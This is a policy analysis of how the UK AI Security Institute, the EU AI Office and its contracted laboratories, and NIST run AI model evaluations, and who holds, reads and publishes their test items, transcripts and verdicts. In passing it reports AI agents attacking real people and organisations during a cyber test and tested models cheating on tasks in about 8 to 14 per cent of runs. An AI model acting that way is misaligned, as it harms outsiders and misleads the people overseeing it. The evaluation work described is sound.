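# Hybrid Arrangements in National AI Evaluation: Government Institutes, Contracted Laboratories and Ownership of the Findings

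## What a government evaluation produces and what it means to own it

An evaluation of an advanced AI model is a set of tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build these models test them before release. Governments now also want evidence from outside those companies, and several have set up public institutes to gather it. The United Kingdom's institute has been testing models since November 2023. A year later, ten members, including Kenya, Japan, the European Union and the United States, founded what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

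A public institute rarely has all the skills it needs. It may hire a company that knows virology or network intrusion, pay academics to write tests, or rely on what developers report about themselves. These arrangements are hybrid because public and private parties share the work, and someone has to decide which of them keeps what it produces.

### From access to a decision

The tester first needs access to the model, often before its public release, and ordinary access is not enough. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what evaluators need: a "helpful only" version of the model as well as the release version, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen task). When a model refuses a question, evaluators learn something about its safeguards but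 little about its underlying knowledge. The institute also wanted technical talks with the developer's staff, and the developer's own test results for calibration. This access gives the tester confidential information from the developer before any testing begins.

Test design starts from a risk model, which traces a path from an ability of the AI model to a harm in the world. Evaluators use it to decide exactly which ability to measure, and then write or choose test items, the individual questions or problems. Some items are questions that software can grade. Others require an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Experts also probe models by hand, and in human uplift studies researchers compare how people do a task with and without the model's help. The institute's 2024 plan arranged these methods in tiers. Automated tests took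 one to two weeks, including the report, and a worrying result triggered slower, more manual work that could last several weeks. Because release dates limited the time for testing, the institute wrote and approved its experiments before the model arrived, along with a draft report containing the headline statements it expected.

The evaluators then run the tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, devotes much of its advice to elicitation, the adjustment of prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. Evaluators must do this on different items from those used for the final score, or they end up measuring how well they tuned. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of items for tuning and the rest for the reported result.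 Each item needs several trials because a model's answers vary even at settings that should remove the randomness. Repeated trials can also reveal behaviour that a single run would probably miss. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the British institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models in July 2026, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

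Evaluators have to choose how to grade each attempt and how to combine repeated attempts. A second AI model often does the grading, following a rubric that experts wrote, and evaluators check a sample of its marks against human ones. To see why combining attempts matters, suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in ten. Its average score is 10 per cent, but if the rule credits any success within ten independent attempts, its expected score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how reliable the model is and the second measures what a patient attacker could get out of it. A reader needs the full logs to compute either figure, and otherwise has to rely on the one in the report.

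The report sets out the scores, their uncertainty and the conditions of the test, and someone then decides how to respond. In the British scheme of early 2024, the developer decided whether to release the model. The institute was not a regulator, as the trade association techUK (2024) pointed out in its summary of the policy.

### The parties

The developer builds the model and controls access to it. The commissioning body, a public office, orders the evaluation and receives the results. It may pass some or all of the testing to a specialist laboratory, which can be a company, a non-profit or a university group. The signatory puts its name to the official result and answers for it, and may be any of these or a separate office. The public bears much of the risk and mostly reads what the others choose to release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*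 mentions AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts as other users of the institute's findings.

A laboratory can be legally separate from a company or regulator and still act for it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, classifies assessments by the interest of whoever performs them. A first-party assessment is done by the maker of the product, a second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the maker and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party assessment. Similarly, a laboratory under a regulator's control performs a second-party assessment, because the standard lists consumer-protection regulators among the bodies that represent users. By this test,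 many evaluators commonly called "third-party" would need to show who controls them to qualify for the term.

### The layers of a finding

A finding consists of test items, transcripts, scores, a written report and sometimes a verdict. Each part can have a different owner and is sensitive for a different reason.

Test questions become less useful when they leak, because a model that has met them in training may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Evaluators call this contamination, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce it. In February 2024 the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Keeping questions private is difficult when a model runs on the developer's servers, because a tester who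 queries the model sends the developer the questions. The institute therefore wants non-logging guarantees, which are promises by the developer not to record what the evaluators send, though how far a tester can rely on such a promise depends largely on its means of checking it.

Transcripts are the full record of each run, including what the tester sent, what the model answered, what an agent did inside the test environment, and how the grading model marked it. Evaluators need them to catch errors, such as when a model finds the answer file instead of solving the task. They are also the most dangerous material an evaluation produces, because a transcript from a test with the safeguards off may contain working advice on a pathogen or an attack, together with the method that got the model to give it. Every transcript also reproduces the question, so leaking transcripts exposes test items.

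Scores reveal less, though competitors can learn from a pre-release score how strong an unannounced model is. Their particular weakness is that people repeat them without the test conditions. In its guide, the network of institutes asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the state of the safeguards next to every result, because the same score means different things under different set-ups.

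The report may contain government secrets as well as trade secrets, such as how an unreleased system works or where its defences fail. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it was still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when they might bear on national security, so even the company that built the model may not see all the findings. One remedy is to write two reports. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, suggests that public bodies could require developers to publish a redacted account of their evaluations and give the authorities a fuller one.

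A verdict is a conclusion reached by applying a rule to the scores, such as that the model is above the threshold or meets the requirement. It is the shortest layer and has the largest consequences, because a release, a sale or a legal duty may depend on it. Many evaluations never reach a verdict. Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting results accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test came about. A public office that receives only scores from a laboratory is therefore poorly placed to interpret them, and may know too little about the verdict it signs.

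### Ownership as a bundle of rights

To "own" a finding, then, could mean several things, and it helps to treat ownership as a bundle of seven rights that different parties can hold:

- To hold a finding is to keep a copy and to control where it sits.
- To read it is a separate matter. By its 2024 account the British institute divided even its own staff into need-to-know groups with named lists, and gave code names to each main company and each pre-deployment test.
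- To use it may mean running the same items on the next model, or repairing the safeguards that failed.
- To publish is to release it to the world.
- To withhold is to stop somebody else from doing so. A laboratory may be free to publish "with consent", which leaves the real power with whoever gives the consent.
- To correct is to change the record. OpenAI released OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its own safety report on its flagship model, on 3 September and revised it on 9 September, adding among other things more on the limits of its alignment tests. An outside laboratory that finds a mistake in a report under a ministry's name may have no such power.
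- To act on a finding is to delay a release, order a fix or ban a product because of it.

A new American programme separates these rights in practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, opened a voluntary testing service in July 2026. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers supply datasets that nobody else can see, model providers supply models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard with each model's name and scores. The model providers learn how their models performed without seeing the questions, and the data providers get measurements of leading models without running the tests themselves. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is not secret but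 needs safeguarding. NIST also disclaims any endorsement of the products. This is an easy case, because participation is voluntary and the programme started with only three tests (on quantum dots, genomics and video) and results from one model, but it does show that one scheme can publish scores and keep test items secret.

Control over an evaluation's findings depends mostly on contracts, secrecy rules and physical possession of the files, and very little on copyright. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a booklet for Parliament, is under Crown copyright and an Open Government Licence. Anyone may reprint the text on the licence's terms, except for material that belongs to third parties. The licence does not give anyone a right to see a test item or a transcript, or oblige the department to publish its next report. Copyright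 protects wording, so a newspaper can restate a published score no matter who wrote the report. A laboratory could keep the copyright in its report and still be barred by its contract with the client from disclosing the contents.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

In everyday speech, people use these three words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI evaluation. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A test does not need a pass mark, so "the model solved 40 per cent of the tasks" is a complete result.

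Certification needs a stated requirement and three further steps. Someone reviews the evidence against the requirement, someone decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets it, and someone issues a statement that it does. Under the standard's strict definition, only a third party can certify. The standard has no term for the same statement from a second party, such as a regulator that signs in the interest of consumers, though most people would still call the regulator's document a certificate. The statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

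Accreditation is a formal statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. *Accreditation vs Certification*, published by the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, UKAS, describes certifiers as "the checkers" and UKAS's own job as checking them. A laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens is not thereby accredited to test other samples. Similarly, competence in grading biology questions would not show that a laboratory is competent to evaluate cyber agents. Even if a developer truthfully announces that an accredited laboratory has tested its model, the announcement does not show that the model passed.

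The AI Security Institute thought in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. Governments that want a signed verdict that a system is safe are asking for more than the institute was then willing to give.

### Four ways to get tests built

Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four ways for a government to get evaluation tests written. Here, "institute" means an AI safety institute or a related public body.

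| Who develops the tests | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| The institute itself | Information security, independence, access to classified information | Resource-intensive; does not help an outside field of evaluators to grow |
| The institute jointly with contracted experts | Specialised expertise, easier oversight, access to classified information | Resource-intensive; coordination costs |
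| Third parties on grants | Growth of the field, replication, room for experiment | Less quality control, oversight and public accountability |
| The AI developers | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

The third row covers rather different cases, because the grant can come from an institute or an AI company. An evaluator that depends on business from the companies it tests has a reason to please them, as the paper acknowledges.

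Governments mix the four because the right choice varies from test to test, even within one field. The paper applies nine criteria, including expertise, secrecy and cost, to worked examples. Developing a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may require classified information and deep access to the model, so the authors would keep that work inside government. For an uplift study that uses only unclassified biology, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They reach the same answer for cyber misuse tests that treat the model as a closed box. These are the authors' judgements, not measured results, but they fit an older pattern. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) drew on nine evaluation regimes in other industries. According to the Oxford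 Martin paper, it found that public bodies, or private bodies they appoint, tend to do more of the work where risks are high and information is sensitive. Too much public involvement, however, may make a regime less efficient.

The four approaches concern who develops a test. A different party may run it or interpret the result, although the boundaries blur, according to the paper. The paper's list of advantages and disadvantages also omits who keeps the test items once the contract or grant ends. Comparing real arrangements therefore requires further questions. Who pays, and could the payer move its funding elsewhere after an unwelcome result? Who does the testing, and who signs the findings? Who holds the items and transcripts afterwards? Who may publish, and whose consent do they need? What protects the findings: a statute, a contract, a server with restricted access, or only a promise?

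## The European Commission and its contracted laboratories

The European Union can test an AI model without the developer's consent, and it pays private laboratories to prepare the tests. The AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are powerful enough, or reach enough people, to seriously harm public health, safety or society across the Union. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

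The AI Office is not a separate legal body. Under the Act, any reference to the office counts as a reference to the Commission, a definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces beside the article on evaluations. The Commission therefore answers for an evaluation even if an outside laboratory did all the work.

### The tender

In the summer of 2025 the European Commission invited bids for six contracts in a tender notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, with the subtitle "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total budget at €9.08 million. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), bids closed on 25 August 2025 and the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Because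 the money is public, a developer cannot punish a laboratory by cutting off its contract with the Commission, though some laboratories may also earn money from developers elsewhere.

| Lot | Subject | Examples of what it covers | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | Help with making or using such weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Finding security holes, scaling up attacks | €2 million |
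| 3 | Loss of control | Models that deceive people or escape their control | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Persuasion that leads people into harm | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Discrimination, threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

The five risk lots involve much the same tasks, in varying amounts. In each, the laboratory holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It builds new evaluation tools, which must be "private to the Commission", and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with those tests. On request, it carries out more complex work, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and human uplift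 studies. Throughout the contract, it briefs the office on new models, incidents, safeguards and elicitation techniques. The sixth lot covers software, support with cloud infrastructure and a method for running many kinds of benchmark, especially those in which the model acts as an agent.

The work on thresholds gives the laboratories more influence than the phrase "technical assistance" suggests, because it lets private specialists help write the rule for judging a model's scores. The Commission takes part in the workshops and presumably has the last word, but an official with no background in virology will find it hard to overrule a virologist on how much help with laboratory work is too much for a model to give.

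### The winners

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists its partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling and governance. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN expertise and Equistamp for engineering the evaluations. The work lasts three years and includes threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will do red-teaming.

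SecureBio (2026), which already had a contract with the American government's testing centre, listed four tasks of its own. It will fit established tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones for biological threats that existing tests don't cover. It will check the quality of the tests and measure how human experts perform on them, so that models' scores can be compared with the experts'. It will also build software to put each new model through the same process.

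The budget for this work is small. If the consortium's contract matches the €1.8 million that the Commission set aside, its six organisations share €600,000 a year. A large uplift study with human participants could use much of that.

Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks (Lot 5). Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) names TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford as collaborators. The project began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It will now design a "technical compliance toolkit" for the same office, so one firm will have worked on both the guidance and the means of checking it.

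The two announcements leave four lots without a confirmed leader: cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation and the evaluation software.

### Who owns the tests

"Private to the Commission" requires new test items to stay secret, which protects them from contamination. It does not settle who holds the copyright, whether the laboratory may keep a copy, or who controls the transcripts from a test run.

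The Commission's standard service contract is the best guide to ownership, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, although the special conditions of the contracts under this tender may change its terms. In the standard version, the Union owns the results, including the intellectual property in anything the contractor creates specifically for it. Material that existed before the contract stays with its owner, who grants the Union a royalty-free, non-exclusive and irrevocable licence to use it. The contractor must protect information the Commission has marked as confidential and may use it only for the contract. It must also take steps to prevent conflicts of interest and report any that arise.

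On those terms, new questions that SecureBio writes for the Commission would belong to the Union. SecureBio would still own the Virology Capabilities Test and could keep using it with other clients. The Commission could therefore run the test without having exclusive use of it, and a developer might already know how its model performs on it. The public tests that the laboratories bring into the framework have this weakness to a greater degree. The Commission's private information is limited to the new questions and the logs and reports from running them.

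A laboratory that wanted to publish those results would probably need the Commission's permission, because the Union owns them and the confidentiality clause may cover them. The contract would not stop the Commission from publishing the results over the laboratory's objection or from withholding them. The laboratory's best protection against misuse of its work is therefore its reputation and the option of not bidding again.

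When a contract ends, the laboratory will keep some of the knowledge the Commission paid for. The people who wrote secret virology questions for the Commission may later write questions for another government or for a developer. The contract can forbid them to reuse a question, but it can do little to stop them using what they learned from writing it.

### Contractors and appointed experts

Supplying tests to the Commission does not make a laboratory an evaluator under the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. An appointed expert examines a particular developer's model under a statutory power, whereas a contractor's duties come mainly from a contract that covers a whole field of risk.

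The Commission can find experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and may keep the successful applicants on a list from which it can choose without another competition. It can appoint experts directly from the scientific panel, a group of independent specialists that the AI Act created to advise the AI Office and alert it to dangerous models. Or it can use an ordinary procurement procedure.

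Experts must meet the Act's criteria for the panel: expertise in AI, independence from developers, and the ability to work carefully and objectively. To judge independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources. It also looks at the expert's contracts with the developer concerned, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must file a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment.

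None of these links automatically disqualifies an expert, because the regulation only obliges the Commission to take them into account. That leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion, perhaps necessarily. Few people specialise in evaluating frontier models, and developers are among the main customers for their skills, so a strict ban on recent contracts would exclude some of the people who know most about how the tests go wrong. The AI Office held a workshop on the question and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

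The same list of factors includes earlier appointments by the Commission, with no indication of whether they count for or against an expert. An expert who has worked for the Commission before may be more experienced, but may also have come to depend on its business. The risk that an evaluator will try to please its client also exists when the client is a regulator.

Developers can object to the choice of an expert but cannot veto it. A developer that thinks an expert fails the criteria may submit reasoned observations, and the Commission may end the appointment if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who no longer protects confidential information adequately. These rules make it difficult for a developer to stall an evaluation by challenging the evaluator.

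The roles of contractor and expert could overlap in practice. The tender includes red-teaming and uplift studies on demand, and FAR.AI expects to assess frontier models. If a model is already on the market, a contractor could do much of this work through the ordinary commercial service, without using Article 92. But if the Commission compels a developer to give access to a model's internals, a laboratory that uses that access would seem to need an appointment. Procurement is one of the permitted routes, so the FAR.AI consortium might qualify, but it is unclear whether a tender that closed a year before the regulation existed would be enough. It would be safer for the Commission to make a separate appointment, with a fresh check of each laboratory's ties to the developer.

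### How the Commission gets access to a model

Article 92 allows an evaluation for two purposes. The Commission may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and that condition does not apply. In either case the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the board's agreement.

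Before demanding access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission then adopts a decision, which must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, the technical means and conditions of access, and the fines for refusing. Under Article 101 of the Act, a fine can reach 3 per cent of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

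Under the European Commission's regulation, that access can extend to the source code, the model weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves), and the infrastructure on which the model runs. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which is close to the position of an embedded evaluator. The AI Office has also sought advice on evaluations of that type through the Commission's *Call for participants*.

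The demand has to fit the purpose of the evaluation, so a check on refusals would not obviously justify taking the weights. In return, the developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the test. The decision can also set a minimum speed and throughput, which matter because an agent test can require thousands of calls to the model. A slow connection could use up the available time or make the agent fail tasks it would otherwise have completed.

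The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This gives it the legal power to demand the non-logging guarantees that the British institute has asked developers for. The Commission would still need a way to check that the logs are off. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure could check, though they would need considerable skill to be sure. Keeping a copy of the weights on a machine that the Commission controls would remove this difficulty, but the Commission would then have to guard weights that are highly valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services.

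Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission act on its findings by asking a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before formally opening proceedings. These measures require only a prima facie finding of an infringement and may include keeping a model off the market. A specialist laboratory has none of these powers, but it can pass evidence of a grave danger to a body that has them.

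### What keeps the findings closed

Article 78 of the AI Act, the main rule on secrecy, obliges the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. The interests it protects include trade secrets (including source code), the effectiveness of investigations, and public and national security. These grounds cover most layers of a finding, including dangerous transcripts and unpublished test items.

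Under the Implementing Regulation, appointed experts must expressly commit to keeping sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission, so an expert cannot deny the Commission access to its own evidence. The Commission assesses each expert's information security before appointing them. Experts are bound to secrecy by more than their contracts, because they must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the rule of professional secrecy that binds EU officials even after they leave their posts.

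Article 78 restricts the Commission as well. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. The duty to delete can conflict with an evaluator's work, since an evaluator may want old transcripts to compare a new model with its predecessor or to recheck a disputed grade. But the Commission has a good reason to keep some records for a long time, because it may need them as evidence. It may fine a developer within five years of an infringement, and each investigative step, such as a request for access to a model, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if a case goes to court).

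### What can open them

A developer has no right under the Implementing Regulation to see the Commission's file during an evaluation. It gains that right when the Commission is considering a fine and notifies it of the preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

The Commission gives the company every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, after redacting business secrets and other confidential information. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the documents on the file without redactions, but they may not show them to the company. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents at its own premises. Any of them who takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it must tell the Commission and confirm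 that they no longer have access to the material.

This arrangement was developed to protect one company's secrets from another, but it would matter a great deal for AI test items. Suppose the Commission accuses a developer of underestimating what its model knows about pathogens, and relies on a high score in a private test. The developer replies that the questions were flawed or that the grading model was too generous. Someone on the developer's side has to read the questions and transcripts to prove this, but if the developer itself gets them, the Commission can hardly use the test on that company's next model. An outside virologist acting for the developer could instead read them in a Commission office and write a critique. This works as long as the virologist can explain the flaw to the developer, or at least to the Commission, without reproducing the question.

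The Commission can withhold some items even from those outside experts. In exceptional circumstances it may refuse or redact a document if disclosure would do more harm to the party that supplied it than good to the defence. The right of access also excludes confidential information and the internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel and some other bodies. The list does not mention appointed experts or contractors, so parties could dispute whether a laboratory's working notes are internal documents. The exclusion does not stop the Commission from disclosing what it needs to prove an infringement. A court may be reluctant to uphold a fine that rests on evidence the defence could not examine, so the Commission might have to choose between securing a fine and keeping a test secret for reuse.

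The Commission can also lift confidentiality itself. If it thinks that information is not secret, or that the interest in disclosure is overriding, it must notify whoever claimed confidentiality and allow a week for objections. If they object, the Commission may still order disclosure by a reasoned decision, which takes effect at least a week later. This procedure could apply to a laboratory whose methods are on the file, just as it could to a developer with a trade secret.

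Members of the public have a weaker claim. Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents may ask for documents the Commission holds, including those it received from others. The Commission can refuse if release would harm public security. It can also refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. EU courts have accepted a general presumption against releasing the files of some kinds of investigation, including competition cases. It is unclear whether they would extend this presumption to AI evaluations. A request for a summary, or for a report on a closed case, would be more likely to succeed than one for test items.

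A laboratory's report becomes open to a public request once the Commission receives it, even if the laboratory keeps some rights in the text.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, and it first used the milder tool, formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

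The Commission sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety and security, including how developers monitor models after release and the independent evaluators they use. The Commission did not name the recipients of this second set, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation.

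The Commission also appears to want to do more of the testing itself. In September a spokesman said it was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology outlet Heise. The statement followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits. The test environments would complement the tender, because private questions are of limited use if the Commission has nowhere secure to run them.

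ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing two of the strongest American models. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reported that ENISA received access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September. Access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 took five months from the company's first announcement in April, with an agreement in principle in June and the handover in September. The power to demand access is in Article 92 of the Act. Clubic presented the testing as one of the first applications of Article 55, which sets out the duties of developers. The long negotiation with Anthropic looks more like a voluntary arrangement than a response to a formal decision with a deadline and a threat of fines.

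Nobody appears to have reported an Article 92 evaluation by early October 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has begun, because neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to announce an evaluation or publish its findings.

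## The United Kingdom's institute inside a ministry

The British government tests frontier models largely with its own staff, at the AI Security Institute. This makes ownership of the findings simpler than in Brussels, because fewer contractors have a claim on them. Access is a harder problem than ownership, because no law obliges a developer to let the institute test a model before release. In September 2026 the American government reportedly asked two developers to withhold their new models from the institute.

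### A unit without a legal personality

The institute is part of a government department and is not a separate legal entity. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, then divided DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the move together with a new AI Taskforce to drive overall strategy. In late November, the institute's website still listed it under DSIT, at the foot of the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

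The institute has no legal personality, so it cannot own a test item or sign a binding contract. The department does both on its behalf, and its ministers can rename the institute, move it or change its priorities without an Act of Parliament. Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. In his letter to Parliament on the change, he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

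The institute has no statutory powers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government would grant it some, the minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach suits a diagnostic tool bought by a hospital, but it offers little control over a model that its developer has not yet deployed. The institute therefore tests models under voluntary agreements. It does not approve or ban them, and it relies on persuasion when it finds something dangerous.

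The institute does have the attention of ministers, who have more power than it does. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the institute's tests showed a large jump in skill at cyber offence. Ministers included that finding in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) and told company leaders to prepare for attacks that had previously required rare expertise. A private laboratory could have published the same result but would have had more trouble getting ministers to write to businesses about it.

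The disadvantage is that the ministers who control the findings have other goals. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that Burnham has said he wants a "sweet spot" between encouraging AI development and making its use safe. A government trying to attract AI companies could be tempted to delay an awkward report about one of them. Unlike a regulator with its own statute, the institute lacks the legal independence to resist.

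### Buying and borrowing expertise

One contract shows how the department buys outside knowledge for the institute, although it did not cover model testing. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the institute provides its secretariat. In the spring of 2025 the department awarded £720,000 to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, to recruit, employ and pay the next edition's writers, designers and proofreaders.

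The department made the award without a competition and gave its reasons in DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice on the government's procurement website. It said that ministers had appointed Bengio directly, that the writers had to answer to him, and that only a contract with his own organisation, Mila, would create that link. It also cited Mila's expertise and its work on the earlier editions. Much of the case rests on the first reason, so ministers had in effect chosen the supplier when they chose the chair. The same could easily happen in model testing, where a government may want a particular virologist and have to contract with that virologist's laboratory.

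DSIT dated the award decision 19 May 2025 and expected the work to run from 3 June to the end of March 2026. Its two notices give the price, the dates and the procedure, but no terms on copyright or on who may publish. According to the notices, Bengio settles the report's final scope, selects the writers and reviews the text. The British government pays for the report but has given an outsider much of the control over its contents, presumably because other countries would trust a purely British document less.

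The institute uses both contracts and looser arrangements for evaluation work. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 2024 bounty for new tests and agent software, an early 2026 study of cyber tasks with the security company Irregular, and grants for outside research. The largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, had £27 million and 60 projects by February 2026. In May 2026 the institute agreed to work with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. Microsoft builds AI models, so the partnership gives a developer some insight into how the government tests.

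Each arrangement carries a different risk for the test items. A grant holder usually wants to publish, which is fine for a method but would make a secret question useless. A bounty hunter could sell a similar task elsewhere, and the institute's own staff can leave for a developer. As with the Commission's contractors, secrecy terms can do little about what these people have learned.

### From selected results to named models

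In February 2024 the institute planned to publish only select portions of its results, with restrictions on anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security, according to the trade association's summary of the plan, *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024).

The practice soon became more open. In November and December 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By 2026 reports on named models were routine, and some were unflattering. In July the institute reported on cheating, which it defined as reaching a goal through actions that break the rules or fall outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol,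 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can do some checking with those figures. The highest rate means about 67 runs with cheating and the lowest about 37, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance if every run were independent. But repeated attempts at the same task tend to give similar results, so the real uncertainty is larger, and only someone with the logs can calculate how much larger. The institute now publishes scores and model names much more freely than in early 2024, but it still withholds test items and raw transcripts because the reasons for keeping them secret have not changed.

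It has also published findings against itself. After its agents attacked real people and organisations during the cyber test of July 2026, the institute released an incident report, an account of its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October. These disclosures are strong evidence that ministers do not suppress everything embarrassing, though they cannot rule out that other findings went unpublished.

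No statute specifies what the institute must publish or when, so the department, and ultimately its ministers, decide. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the institute on 30 November 2026 to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. Publication suited him because he was about to cite those risks in arguing for an international agreement, but he could presumably have kept the letter private if it had not.

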